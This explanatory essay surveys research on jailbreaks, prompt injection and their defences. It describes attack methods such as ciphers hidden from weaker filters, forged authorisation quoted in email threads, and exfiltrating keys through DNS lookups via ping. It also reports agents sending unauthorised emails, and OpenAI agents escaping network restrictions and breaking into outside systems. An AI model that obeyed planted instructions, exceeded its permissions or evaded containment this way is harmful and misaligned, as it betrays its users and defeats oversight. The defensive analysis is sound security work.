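Checking the input can fail too, even though a user who wants to use a cipher has to explain it somewhere. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen if the filter is much faster than the model it protects. Filters usually are faster, since a company wouldn't want to run a second model of the same size on every message. If a filter were as capable as the model, someone would also have to make sure it was safe, and the company might as well use it in place of the model.

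The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is a calculation that takes a long time for anyone who doesn't know a secret shortcut. The puzzle is to find:

r<sup>2<sup>t</sup></sup> mod n

This means squaring r, then squaring the result, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, which is the product of two secret primes.

If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, someone who doesn't know the factors of 77 has to do ten squarings in a row to get 16. The person who set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so he can divide the exponent, 2<sup>10</sup> or 1,024, by 6 × 10 and use the remainder, 4, in its place. He gets 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 almost immediately. Anyone can factor 77, but nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two very large primes on an ordinary computer. The attacker can make the squarings take as long as he likes by increasing t.

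The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key, and hides the result in the wording of an ordinary message. A language model picks each word partly at random, and encrypted text looks random, so he can generate the message by using the encrypted request in place of the model's random numbers. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this message from an innocent one, but the slower model it protects can recover the hidden text, solve the puzzle and carry out the request.

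The model would do this only if someone had built it to. Ball and colleagues prove that there are some models that no faster filter can protect, not that this is true of every model, and they acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They prove a similar result for filters that check outputs, even when the filter is more powerful than the model. The harm in that result is also artificial, because an output is defined as harmful based on a message hidden in its wording.

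Ball and colleagues reply that contrived flaws tend to become real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million in an attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum by exploiting a weakness that had once seemed only theoretical. The UK AI Security Institute describes a cruder form of Ball and colleagues' own attack, in which a user talks to a strong model in a code that its weaker monitor can't read.

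Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that no such rewriter can do all three of the following: leave every safe prompt unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every output safe. Suppose each prompt has a risk score and counts as safe if the score is below 5, and a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to a prompt that scores exactly 5, which isn't safe. The rewriter leaves the safe prompts unchanged, and because it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must leave the unsafe one unchanged too.

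The proof is correct, and a computer has checked it, but it covers few of the defences companies use. A classifier that blocks some prompts lacks the second property, because it treats nearly identical prompts quite differently when they fall on opposite sides of its cutoff. Bhatt and colleagues exclude such classifiers, as well as safety training and output filters. They also guarantee only a mild failure, in which a prompt falls exactly on the line between safe and unsafe. To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, they need a separate result with extra conditions, including that the risk rises steeply enough near that line.

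### Gödel and the guardrails

Apostol Vassilev of NIST makes the most sweeping claim. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), he argues that any set of guardrails, on any present or future AI system, will let some harmful prompt through. He bases this on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved.

His proof uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of the theorem, which concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n". Here x is a harmful prompt and n is a large number. Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for some x. Then someone could write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of a statement of this form for n, and prints the x in that statement. The program would be short, because almost the only part of it that grows with n is n itself,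 which takes few digits to write. So a program shorter than n would output that x, which contradicts the proven statement. The checker therefore cannot prove any such statement once n is large enough, although infinitely many are true.

Chaitin's theorem concerns the length of programs. A guardrail needs to determine whether a prompt is harmful, not find the shortest program that could print it, and the proof doesn't connect the two questions. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack without contradicting the theorem. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

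### Can a model refuse reliably and still be useful?

If filters fall short, the model itself has to refuse. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, examine what it would take for refusals to withstand jailbreaks. They treat the change from a refused prompt to a successful jailbreak as a smooth path through the space of the model's numerical inputs. At any point on the path, some small changes to the input alter the harmful meaning that the model detects in the prompt, and others do not.

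Now consider the small change that would do most to move the model from refusing to answering, and remove from it whatever would alter the harmful meaning. Chen and colleagues call what remains a refusal-escape direction:

R = P<sub>⊥</sub>(J\*y)

In this formula, y is the direction in the model's last hidden state that corresponds to answering, J\* maps y back to a change in the input, and P<sub>⊥</sub> removes the part of that change that affects the meaning. If R is not zero, an attacker can push the model towards answering while it still represents the request as harmful.

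Eliminating R would require the model's refusals to depend only on the harmful meaning. Chen and colleagues show that some fixed parts of the network, such as the steps that rescale the hidden states, contribute to R except in special circumstances, so the trainable parts would have to cancel those contributions exactly. They then assume that the functions involved are analytic, meaning so smooth that their values in one small region determine their values everywhere else. A model that cancelled R exactly around harmful prompts would therefore have to follow the same formula around harmless ones. If being helpful on harmless prompts requires anything different, no model can both eliminate R around harmful prompts and be helpful on harmless ones.

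Chen and colleagues don't prove that helpfulness always requires something different, and they say that making R small may be enough. There is some mathematical reason to think so, because an analytic function can be arbitrarily close to zero in one bounded region and far from zero in another. The trade-off is certain only for perfect cancellation. They also make the simplifying assumption that harmful meaning corresponds to a definite set of directions at each point.

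Their experiments used five downloadable models and five kinds of jailbreak, with 100 successful attacks for each combination. Refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the measured shift towards answering. That result is partly due to the set-up, because the researchers identified the meaning-changing directions from the original prompt alone. Any change within the tokens that a jailbreak added therefore counted as leaving the meaning intact, even if those tokens changed it.

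### When the lie is not an instruction

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that an attacker could fool even a model that always knew where each piece of text came from. In the paper's example, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The model can correctly treat the email as data and still have to decide whether to believe the claim of approval. If a defence makes the model ignore all such claims, it will also turn down refunds that the head of department really did approve.

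Agents also have to follow some of the instructions they find in outside text. A user may ask an agent to work through a colleague's list of requests or to use a file that explains how to do a job. An agent with a rule against obeying outside text could not do either task.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe what goes wrong in these cases using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. According to the theory, whether it is right to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a patient's test result can properly go from the laboratory to her doctor but not from her doctor to her employer. The norms depend on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it may be passed on, such as the patient's consent.

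Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five headings to anything an agent does. In the refund email, the attacker misstates the condition by claiming an approval that nobody gave. An attacker who plants a command under a forged system label misstates the sender. An attacker can also state all five correctly and argue that the action is in the user's interest, for example by saying that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today.

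Their impossibility proof compares two situations. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other a thief invented it. Suppose that after all the checks the agent can make, it has exactly the same information in both. It must then pay with the same probability, p, in both:

P(pays the thief) + P(refuses the honest claim) = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that always pays will pay every thief of this kind. If it never pays, it will refuse every honest claimant, and if it pays half the time, it will pay half the thieves and refuse half the honest claimants.

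This proof would apply equally to a human clerk, because it assumes nothing about neural networks. It holds only if the two situations look the same to the agent. If the agent can phone the head of department, or if approvals carry a digital signature that a thief can't forge, the problem disappears for that case. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and they don't prove that every agent will face such a pair of situations. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents work more independently, because an attacker can invent any context, while each method of checking covers only some claims.

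The equation also gives error rates, not numbers of errors. If one refund email in ten thousand is false, an agent that accepts them all will seldom be wrong, at least until thieves learn this and send more false ones.

### A forged note from the user

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant on 4,200 pairs of emails in which the two emails differed by only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two widely available injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. The test is hard for a detector because the answer depends on what the user authorised, and the detector received only the email.

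They also gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and to SecAlign, a version of that model that other researchers had trained to resist injections. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim made little difference, and the main problem was that both models were bad at sticking to what the user had asked for.

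A stronger attack used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write emails targeting an assistant that also ran on Sonnet 4.6. The attacking model had three separate runs at each of 150 scenarios and revised each email up to 15 times in response to feedback. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message lower in the thread, in which the user said the assistant could handle such things. In one case, the assistant reasoned that the user had "explicitly stated" this.

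These results are less damaging to the idea of separating instructions from data than Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest. The forged message was in an email from a stranger, and a model that kept track of sources would have treated the whole thread as the stranger's text. The assistant's instructions also told it not to ask the user before sending, which ruled out the easiest check. An assistant that could not send email while summarising would have been safe from all of these attacks.

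Two further experiments involved no forgery. In one, the user gave a colleague permission to request certain kinds of action, and the colleague requested something outside that permission. In the other, an email thread contained one request the user had authorised and one he had not, which was to write to someone outside the organisation. The table gives the share of cases in which each model carried out the unauthorised request.

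| Model | Request outside permission, no earlier requests | The same, after a history of proper requests | Outside email, no stated limit | Outside email, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.2 | not given | not given | 65% | 12% |

When the user said in one sentence that outside messages needed his approval, two of the three models sent no unauthorised emails. Failures that are so easy to prevent don't look like a fundamental limitation. They do show how much an agent has to guess when a user gives casual instructions, as most users do.

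### How much does perfection matter?

These proofs rule out perfect protection under certain conditions, but they don't show how often attacks will succeed. Hardly anything else in computer security is perfect either. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for and the computer runs the excess as code. Like a language model, an ordinary computer keeps instructions and data in the same place. Buffer overflows were brought under control by about thirty years of partial fixes, followed by programming languages that prevent the error. People kept using computers throughout, and Pant and colleagues say that partial defences against prompt injection are worth having too.

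Partial defences can also make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute's experts have needed much longer to break newer safeguards against biological misuse, and no impossibility proof rules out that trend continuing. A thief who expects to steal $3 from each victim will not spend $14,000 on a jailbreak, although a hostile government might.

The leading companies seem to expect to manage the problem indefinitely. OpenAI's Dane Stuckey compared prompt injections to computer viruses, which nobody has eliminated. Anthropic has a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it would have little use for if it expected to prevent them all.

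People fall for false claims too, and organisations still let them answer email and pay invoices. Companies limit the risk by requiring a second signature on large payments and having staff ring any supplier who suddenly changes bank details. They don't require proof that an accountant can never be fooled. By the same standard, an AI agent needs to be about as hard to fool as the person who would otherwise do the job, and to work under similar controls.

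The comparison with people has limits, because an attacker can make far more attempts on a model than on a person. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) repeated harmful requests to small downloadable models up to 10,000 times, adding random noise to the input each time. He set the noise so that only 1–5% of attempts succeeded on average, but the share of requests that a model refused every time kept falling as the number of attempts grew. Adding noise this way requires direct access to the model. A company can suspend a customer who makes thousands of suspicious requests, but it can't stop someone from practising on his own copy of a model.

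A successful trick can also be reused on other victims. People differ in their habits and suspicions, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, and different models share some of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent the best emails their attacker had written for Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, to assistants running on other companies' models. The emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

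## Can systems be built so that a bypass does little damage?

A phone can run a stranger's app without letting it read other apps' files, because the operating system checks each request and blocks any that isn't allowed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the language model inside an agent the same way. The researchers, from Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions, want rules that hold whatever the model does, even if it is manipulated or behaves badly. Pant and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover systems in which ordinary software makes the control decisions.

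### Rules outside the model

In such a system, the model can only propose an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. Ordinary software called a reference monitor checks each proposal against a written policy and allows or blocks it. An injection may still fool the model into proposing a harmful action, but the monitor blocks the action if the policy forbids it. The monitor, the policy and the software that isolates the model form the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the system to be secure.

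The researchers take five principles from older work on computer security:

- Least privilege: each part of the system gets only the permissions its task requires.
- Tamper resistance: an attacker can't alter the trusted computing base.
- Complete mediation: the monitor checks every request, and no route avoids it.
- Secure information flow: sensitive data never reaches a place the policy forbids, even indirectly.
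- Human weak link: the design allows for people who approve things without understanding them or who set the policy wrongly.

They then look at eleven attacks on real products and ask which principles each product broke.

| Target | What the attack did | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, mediation, information flow |
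| Devin, a coding agent | Put the agent's file system on the public internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin again | Sent stored secrets to the attacker | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT's memory | Stored an instruction that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp, a coding agent | Changed the agent's own settings to allow malicious commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
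| DeepSeek | Ran a script that stole the user's login token | Mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools | Produced hidden codes that hijacked the user's terminal | Mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details to the attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |
| Cursor, a code editor | Leaked credentials after reading a planted work ticket | Least privilege, information flow |
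| Claude Code | Leaked keys through a network command | Least privilege, information flow |
| Computer-use agents | Had the agent paste a malicious command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

All eleven attacks broke the information-flow principle, and six broke least privilege. The sample is narrow because Johann Rehberger demonstrated ten of them. Sorting the attacks also involves judgement. For example, the researchers list least privilege as broken when they discuss the ChatGPT case, but not in their summary.

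### How a key leaked through a ping

In the Claude Code attack, a developer has the agent work on a project in which one code file contains a planted instruction to read a file of secret keys and send them out. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but Anthropic had mistakenly allowed `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable, to run without approval. The attack therefore used `ping`. Before `ping` contacts a computer, it looks up the computer's name on the internet. The agent put the stolen data into the name, so the lookup carried the data to a server the attacker controlled.

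Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, propose letting such commands contact only domains that the user trusts or has approved. With that rule, the monitor would have blocked contact with the unfamiliar domain, however the attacker had worded the planted command. An information-flow rule that kept anything derived from the key file on the machine would cover more, because it would also block leaks through harmless-looking commands that someone forgot to restrict.

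### Dropping to the stranger's privileges

David C passed on a version of least privilege that doesn't require a list of commands. Under this rule, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A model reading text from several people should keep only the privileges they all share.

This is stricter than the common precaution of giving an agent the same permissions as its user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers that precaution for an assistant that books hotels and meetings. It stops a malicious user from reading a colleague's calendar, but if a hotel's description contains a planted command, the assistant still reads the command while holding all of the user's permissions.

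If the stricter rule applied to a single model, it would prevent much of what people want assistants to do. For example, an assistant that had read a stranger's email couldn't check the user's calendar to answer it. Designers therefore divide the agent into parts, so that the rule restricts only the part that reads untrusted text.

### Six ways to divide an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for doing this:

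1. Action selector: the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results.
2. Plan-then-execute: the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside text.
3. Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another component combines the answers.
4. Dual LLM: a privileged model has tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass the results along without seeing them.
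5. Code-then-execute: the model writes a program for the whole task, and the program calls the tools.
6. Context minimisation: the software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query, so the message can't influence how the model words the reply.

One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is the recruiter's problem. In the map-reduce version, an isolated model scores each CV on criteria chosen in advance, and the software returns the candidates with the highest scores. A hidden line telling the model to reject everyone else has no effect, because no model reads more than one CV. The candidate can still use hidden text to raise his own score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that he could also do that by sending an especially good-looking CV. But the recruiter can read and question a boast, and she can't see white text on a white page.

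Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their security claims on what each design makes impossible, and their case studies contain no attack tests. Some designs greatly limit what an agent can do. In the safest version of a coding agent, the agent can't read other people's code or documentation. It gets only a formal list of the functions it may call, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs.

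### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops the code-then-execute pattern into a full system. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe:

1. A planner model, which receives only the user's request, writes a short program. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries, and emails the result to John Doe's address.
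2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program reaches the calendar entries, the interpreter gives them to a quarantined model without tools and stores its answer. The planner never sees the entries or the answer.
4. The interpreter enforces policies on where each piece of data may go.

A command planted in a calendar entry can change what John Doe reads, but it can't add a step to the program or change the address.

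This works best when a tool's purpose is clear from its name, as with "send email". It is harder for an agent that uses a computer by viewing the screen and clicking, because the planner has to write instructions for a screen it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo's simpler tools. About half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

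On OSWorld, a test of realistic computer tasks, this version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without isolation. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%. Foerster and colleagues measure the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which assumes somebody can pick out the successful one.

The design guarantees that the agent takes no action outside the plan, but an attacker can still influence which branch of the plan it follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, nearly every plan for using a website includes a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. They left out CaMeL's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's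 code and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw, and devised attacks aimed at each check.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow integrity. Control-flow integrity means that every action belongs to the approved plan. Data-flow integrity means that the outcome stays within what the user authorised, even when it depends on untrusted data. Planning in advance provides only control-flow integrity.

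### Letting only numbers and choices through

Some tasks are impossible if the privileged model learns nothing from the untrusted text. For example, an agent can't fix a bug without knowing what the bug report says. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model pass information to the privileged model in four forms: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the designer wrote. The quarantined model can pass a score between 0 and 10, for instance, but not free text, which could contain a command.

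Their bug-fixing agent works in four steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores the code, and returns a bug category from a fixed list along with file and line numbers.
2. A planner that has not seen the report uses this information to write three possible repair plans.
3. A quarantined judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
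4. The privileged agent carries out that plan on a clean copy of the code.

The researchers built an ordinary version and a protected version of each of three agents. The shopping agent had to read product reviews, and the scheduling agent had to negotiate meeting times by email.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
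|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Protection barely reduced the agent's performance on tasks where a few numbers or time slots captured everything it needed. When the agent worked from bug reports, which depend on explanation, protection reduced the number of bugs it fixed by about a third.

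Jacob and colleagues tried only one prepared injection on each agent, so the zeros alone are weak evidence of security. The guarantee comes from the design and covers only the text that the designer chose to distrust. The shopping agent turns each review into two scores, but the rest of the product page reaches the privileged model as text, so a dishonest seller could plant a command in the description. The bug-fixing agent treats the bug report as untrusted and the code as trusted, although the INFUSE tests included commands planted in such files.

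### Marking data inside the model

All of these designs assume that the model itself can't keep instructions and data apart. Other researchers are trying to change that. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give a word a different list of numbers depending on whether it enters the model as an instruction or as data. The software marks each token as instruction or data, and for data it takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

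(a, b) → (−b, a)

A pair such as (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The model can still recover the word's meaning after the rotation, and it can detect the word's role from the first layer. An attacker can't forge the marking by writing a fake label, because the software marks text according to where it came from.

Zverev and colleagues tested this on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which they trained on ordinary instructions without examples of attacks. They measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it obeys the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. Models trained with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than models trained with ordinary text markers. On four sets of indirect injections, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, 15.3% to 8.8%, 45.6%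 to 28.1%, and 45% to 36%. On four sets of direct injections, ASIDE helped noticeably on two and little or not at all on the other two.

ASIDE models obeyed a planted command almost twice as often when the researchers gave it the unrotated numbers used for instructions. This is stronger evidence than Ye and colleagues' probes could provide that perceived role affects obedience, though it comes from models trained to use the marking.

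Later papers report larger gains. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes an add-on that leaves the model's own weights unchanged. On 165 direct attacks that Zverev and colleagues had also used, it cut the success rate from 50.9% to 8.5%. ASIDE's best result on the same attacks, with a comparable model, was a drop from 49.9% to 36.6%.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also mark the source in the attention mechanism. The score that sets how much weight position i gives to position j usually depends only on their hidden states, h. Zhang and colleagues add a term for the sources, r, of the two positions:

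score<sub>ij</sub> = h<sub>i</sub> · h<sub>j</sub> / √d + b(r<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>j</sub>)

Here d is the length of the list of numbers. Training makes b strongly negative when the model's own answer attends to outside text, and leaves it near zero when the answer attends to the user's message. The designers report attack success near zero on four sets of injections, and robustness even against attackers with full access to the model, with little loss of usefulness. Full access makes the test demanding, but the designers ran it themselves. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences whose developers had reported similar figures, so outside attackers should test this one too.

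Zverev and colleagues see their method as one to combine with systems such as CaMeL. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also treats robust models as useful but insufficient.

### Who writes the policy?

A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it has, so someone has to write a good one. The makers of a phone app know what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's task changes with every request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to post a comment on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work on issue 745 is finished. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, and forbids everything else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change when the agent may already have a stranger's text in its context.

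If another language model writes the policy, an attacker may be able to fool that model too. Requests such as "don't share anything sensitive" are also hard to express in a fixed policy language, since what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. Developers can ask the user to decide, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve unsafe actions. Thacker's fixes for the email assistant avoid some of this difficulty because that application has only a few ways to send data out.

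Tracking information through a language model is difficult because the model mixes everything it reads. The software can label each document with its source, but the only safe assumption is that the model's output carries every label from its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. After a few steps, everything counts as both secret and untrusted, and the policy blocks legitimate work.

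Isolation can also fail outright. The researchers discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and tests with some safeguards off, escaped their network restrictions. The agents communicated with one another and sent requests to the wider internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The researchers argue that the incident doesn't show that containment is impossible, because the package service violated complete mediation. That is fair, but engineers still have to find every such route before a capable agent does.

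Bad data can still do harm when a sound policy is correctly enforced and the agent obeys no planted command. For example, a misleading bug report can send a bug-fixing agent to the wrong file. A plan written in advance also cannot include steps that appear only in what the agent reads, such as a colleague's list of requests.

### When the answer is the harm

None of this stops a user from getting a model to explain how to make a weapon. The user is allowed to message the chatbot, the chatbot is supposed to reply, and the harm comes from the content of the reply, so a policy about files and network connections has nothing to block. Companies therefore rely on safeguard classifiers.

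The original Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. In the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by checking in two stages. A simple probe reads the hidden states that the main model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run on every conversation. If the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

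final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack this system and three earlier designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
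| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that got the system to answer all eight questions. Against the oldest design in the table, testers had found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each.

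The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If discoveries came at random, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence. Boundary Point Jailbreaking has since got past Anthropic's classifiers too.

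Few users would notice a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, but this is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. In tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so researchers are likely to be refused more often than most users. Programmers had a similar experience when Anthropic tightened Fable 5's hacking classifier.

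## Is it an AI safety risk?

People disagree about whether prompt injection and jailbreaks are an AI safety risk partly because the two professions working on them use the word "safety" differently. Permissions and reference monitors come from computer security, while refusal training and weapons classifiers come mostly from teams that describe their work as AI safety. The rest of the dispute is about whether the attacks could lead to a catastrophe, and whether a model has really learned the values its makers tried to teach it if the attacks work on it.

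### What do "safety" and "security" mean?

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or working conditions are uncertain. AI security is its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, so that Bob will notice if noise on the line has garbled it. But an attacker who changes the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. To protect against this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

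By this definition, a chatbot's hallucinations and biases are safety problems, while prompt injection and jailbreaking are security problems. The definition separates some failures that may look alike inside the model. If a model copies a user's stray remark into a document it is editing, that is a safety failure because nobody meant any harm, whereas obeying a command that a stranger planted in the document is a security failure.

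*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. A jailbreak is then a security failure when the guardrail fails, and any harm that follows, such as a poisoning, is a safety failure. Qi and colleagues use this distinction to explain why people talk past each other about jailbreaks. Critics say a jailbroken model's bomb instructions are too naive and impractical to be dangerous, security researchers reply that the guardrail still failed, and both can be right. Qi and colleagues favour studying guardrails for their own sake, because they expect the harm behind them to grow as models improve. The later finding that a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 keeps most of its accuracy supports that expectation.

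The two fields also measure success differently. Suppose L(m, x) is the harm that model m does when it receives input x. Safety work mostly tries to reduce the average harm over ordinary use, D. Security work tries to reduce the worst harm that an attacker can cause with any input in the set A available to him:

safety: minimise E<sub>x∼D</sub>[L(m, x)]

security: minimise max<sub>x∈A</sub> L(m, x)

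If one CV in ten thousand contains a command that fools the recruiter's model, the average harm per CV barely changes, but the harm from the worst CV is the same as if every CV contained such a command. Qi and colleagues therefore object to citing jailbreaks as proof that refusal training is useless. The training reduces accidental harm, even though attackers can get round it.

Official usage varies too. NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. The US National Science Foundation excluded research on adversaries from a programme on safe learning systems, while the military research agency DARPA funded such research under a different programme. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, defined safety more broadly. According to Lin and colleagues, it counted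 preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety, which makes a jailbreak for weapons advice a safety problem by definition. Qi and colleagues worry that if these meanings get mixed up, researchers might call for AI safety rules with attackers in mind, and officials who use the narrower meaning might write rules that leave attackers out.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), a working draft, distinguishes AI systems that misbehave with no attacker present, attackers who craft inputs to get results they choose, and people who use AI directly to produce something harmful. Prompt injection clearly belongs in the second category. Jailbreaks do too, but people usually jailbreak a model to use it for harm, so jailbreaks also fit the third.

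Someone who calls jailbreaks "a security problem, not a safety problem" may therefore agree with a safety researcher on all the facts. But some disagreements remain whichever definition people adopt.

### Could a jailbreak lead to a catastrophe?

The most direct reason to call jailbreaks a safety risk is that companies rely on refusals and classifiers to keep dangerous help from people who want to kill many others. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes the case that worries people most. A small group without top experts tries to make a biological weapon and gets stuck, perhaps as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. A capable model could help the group continue by giving it the equivalent of many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give.

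Even if a jailbreak gave the group a real capability gain, other obstacles could still stop the group. Greenblatt focuses on those obstacles. He accepts that jailbreaks could enable a catastrophe and that robust models would help, but he thinks a company that serves its models over the internet could manage the risk even if they were as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 or Claude 2.

He would first remove biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data. Researchers who need it would get a separate model, and the company would check their passports and charge them perhaps five times as much. Several other models would monitor their questions and the answers. To make the monitors hard to fool all at once, the company would build them differently. Some would receive only the question or only the answer, and others would receive a paraphrase or a version with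 random parts missing. Human experts would read the most suspicious exchanges. Anyone caught attempting a jailbreak would lose access, and anyone caught seeking help with a weapon would also face an FBI investigation.

The monitors wouldn't have to be very good, because the group needs many answers and the company needs to catch it only once. Suppose the group needs 100 answers, and each query has a 5% chance of leading to its discovery. The chance that the company catches it before it finishes is:

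1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%

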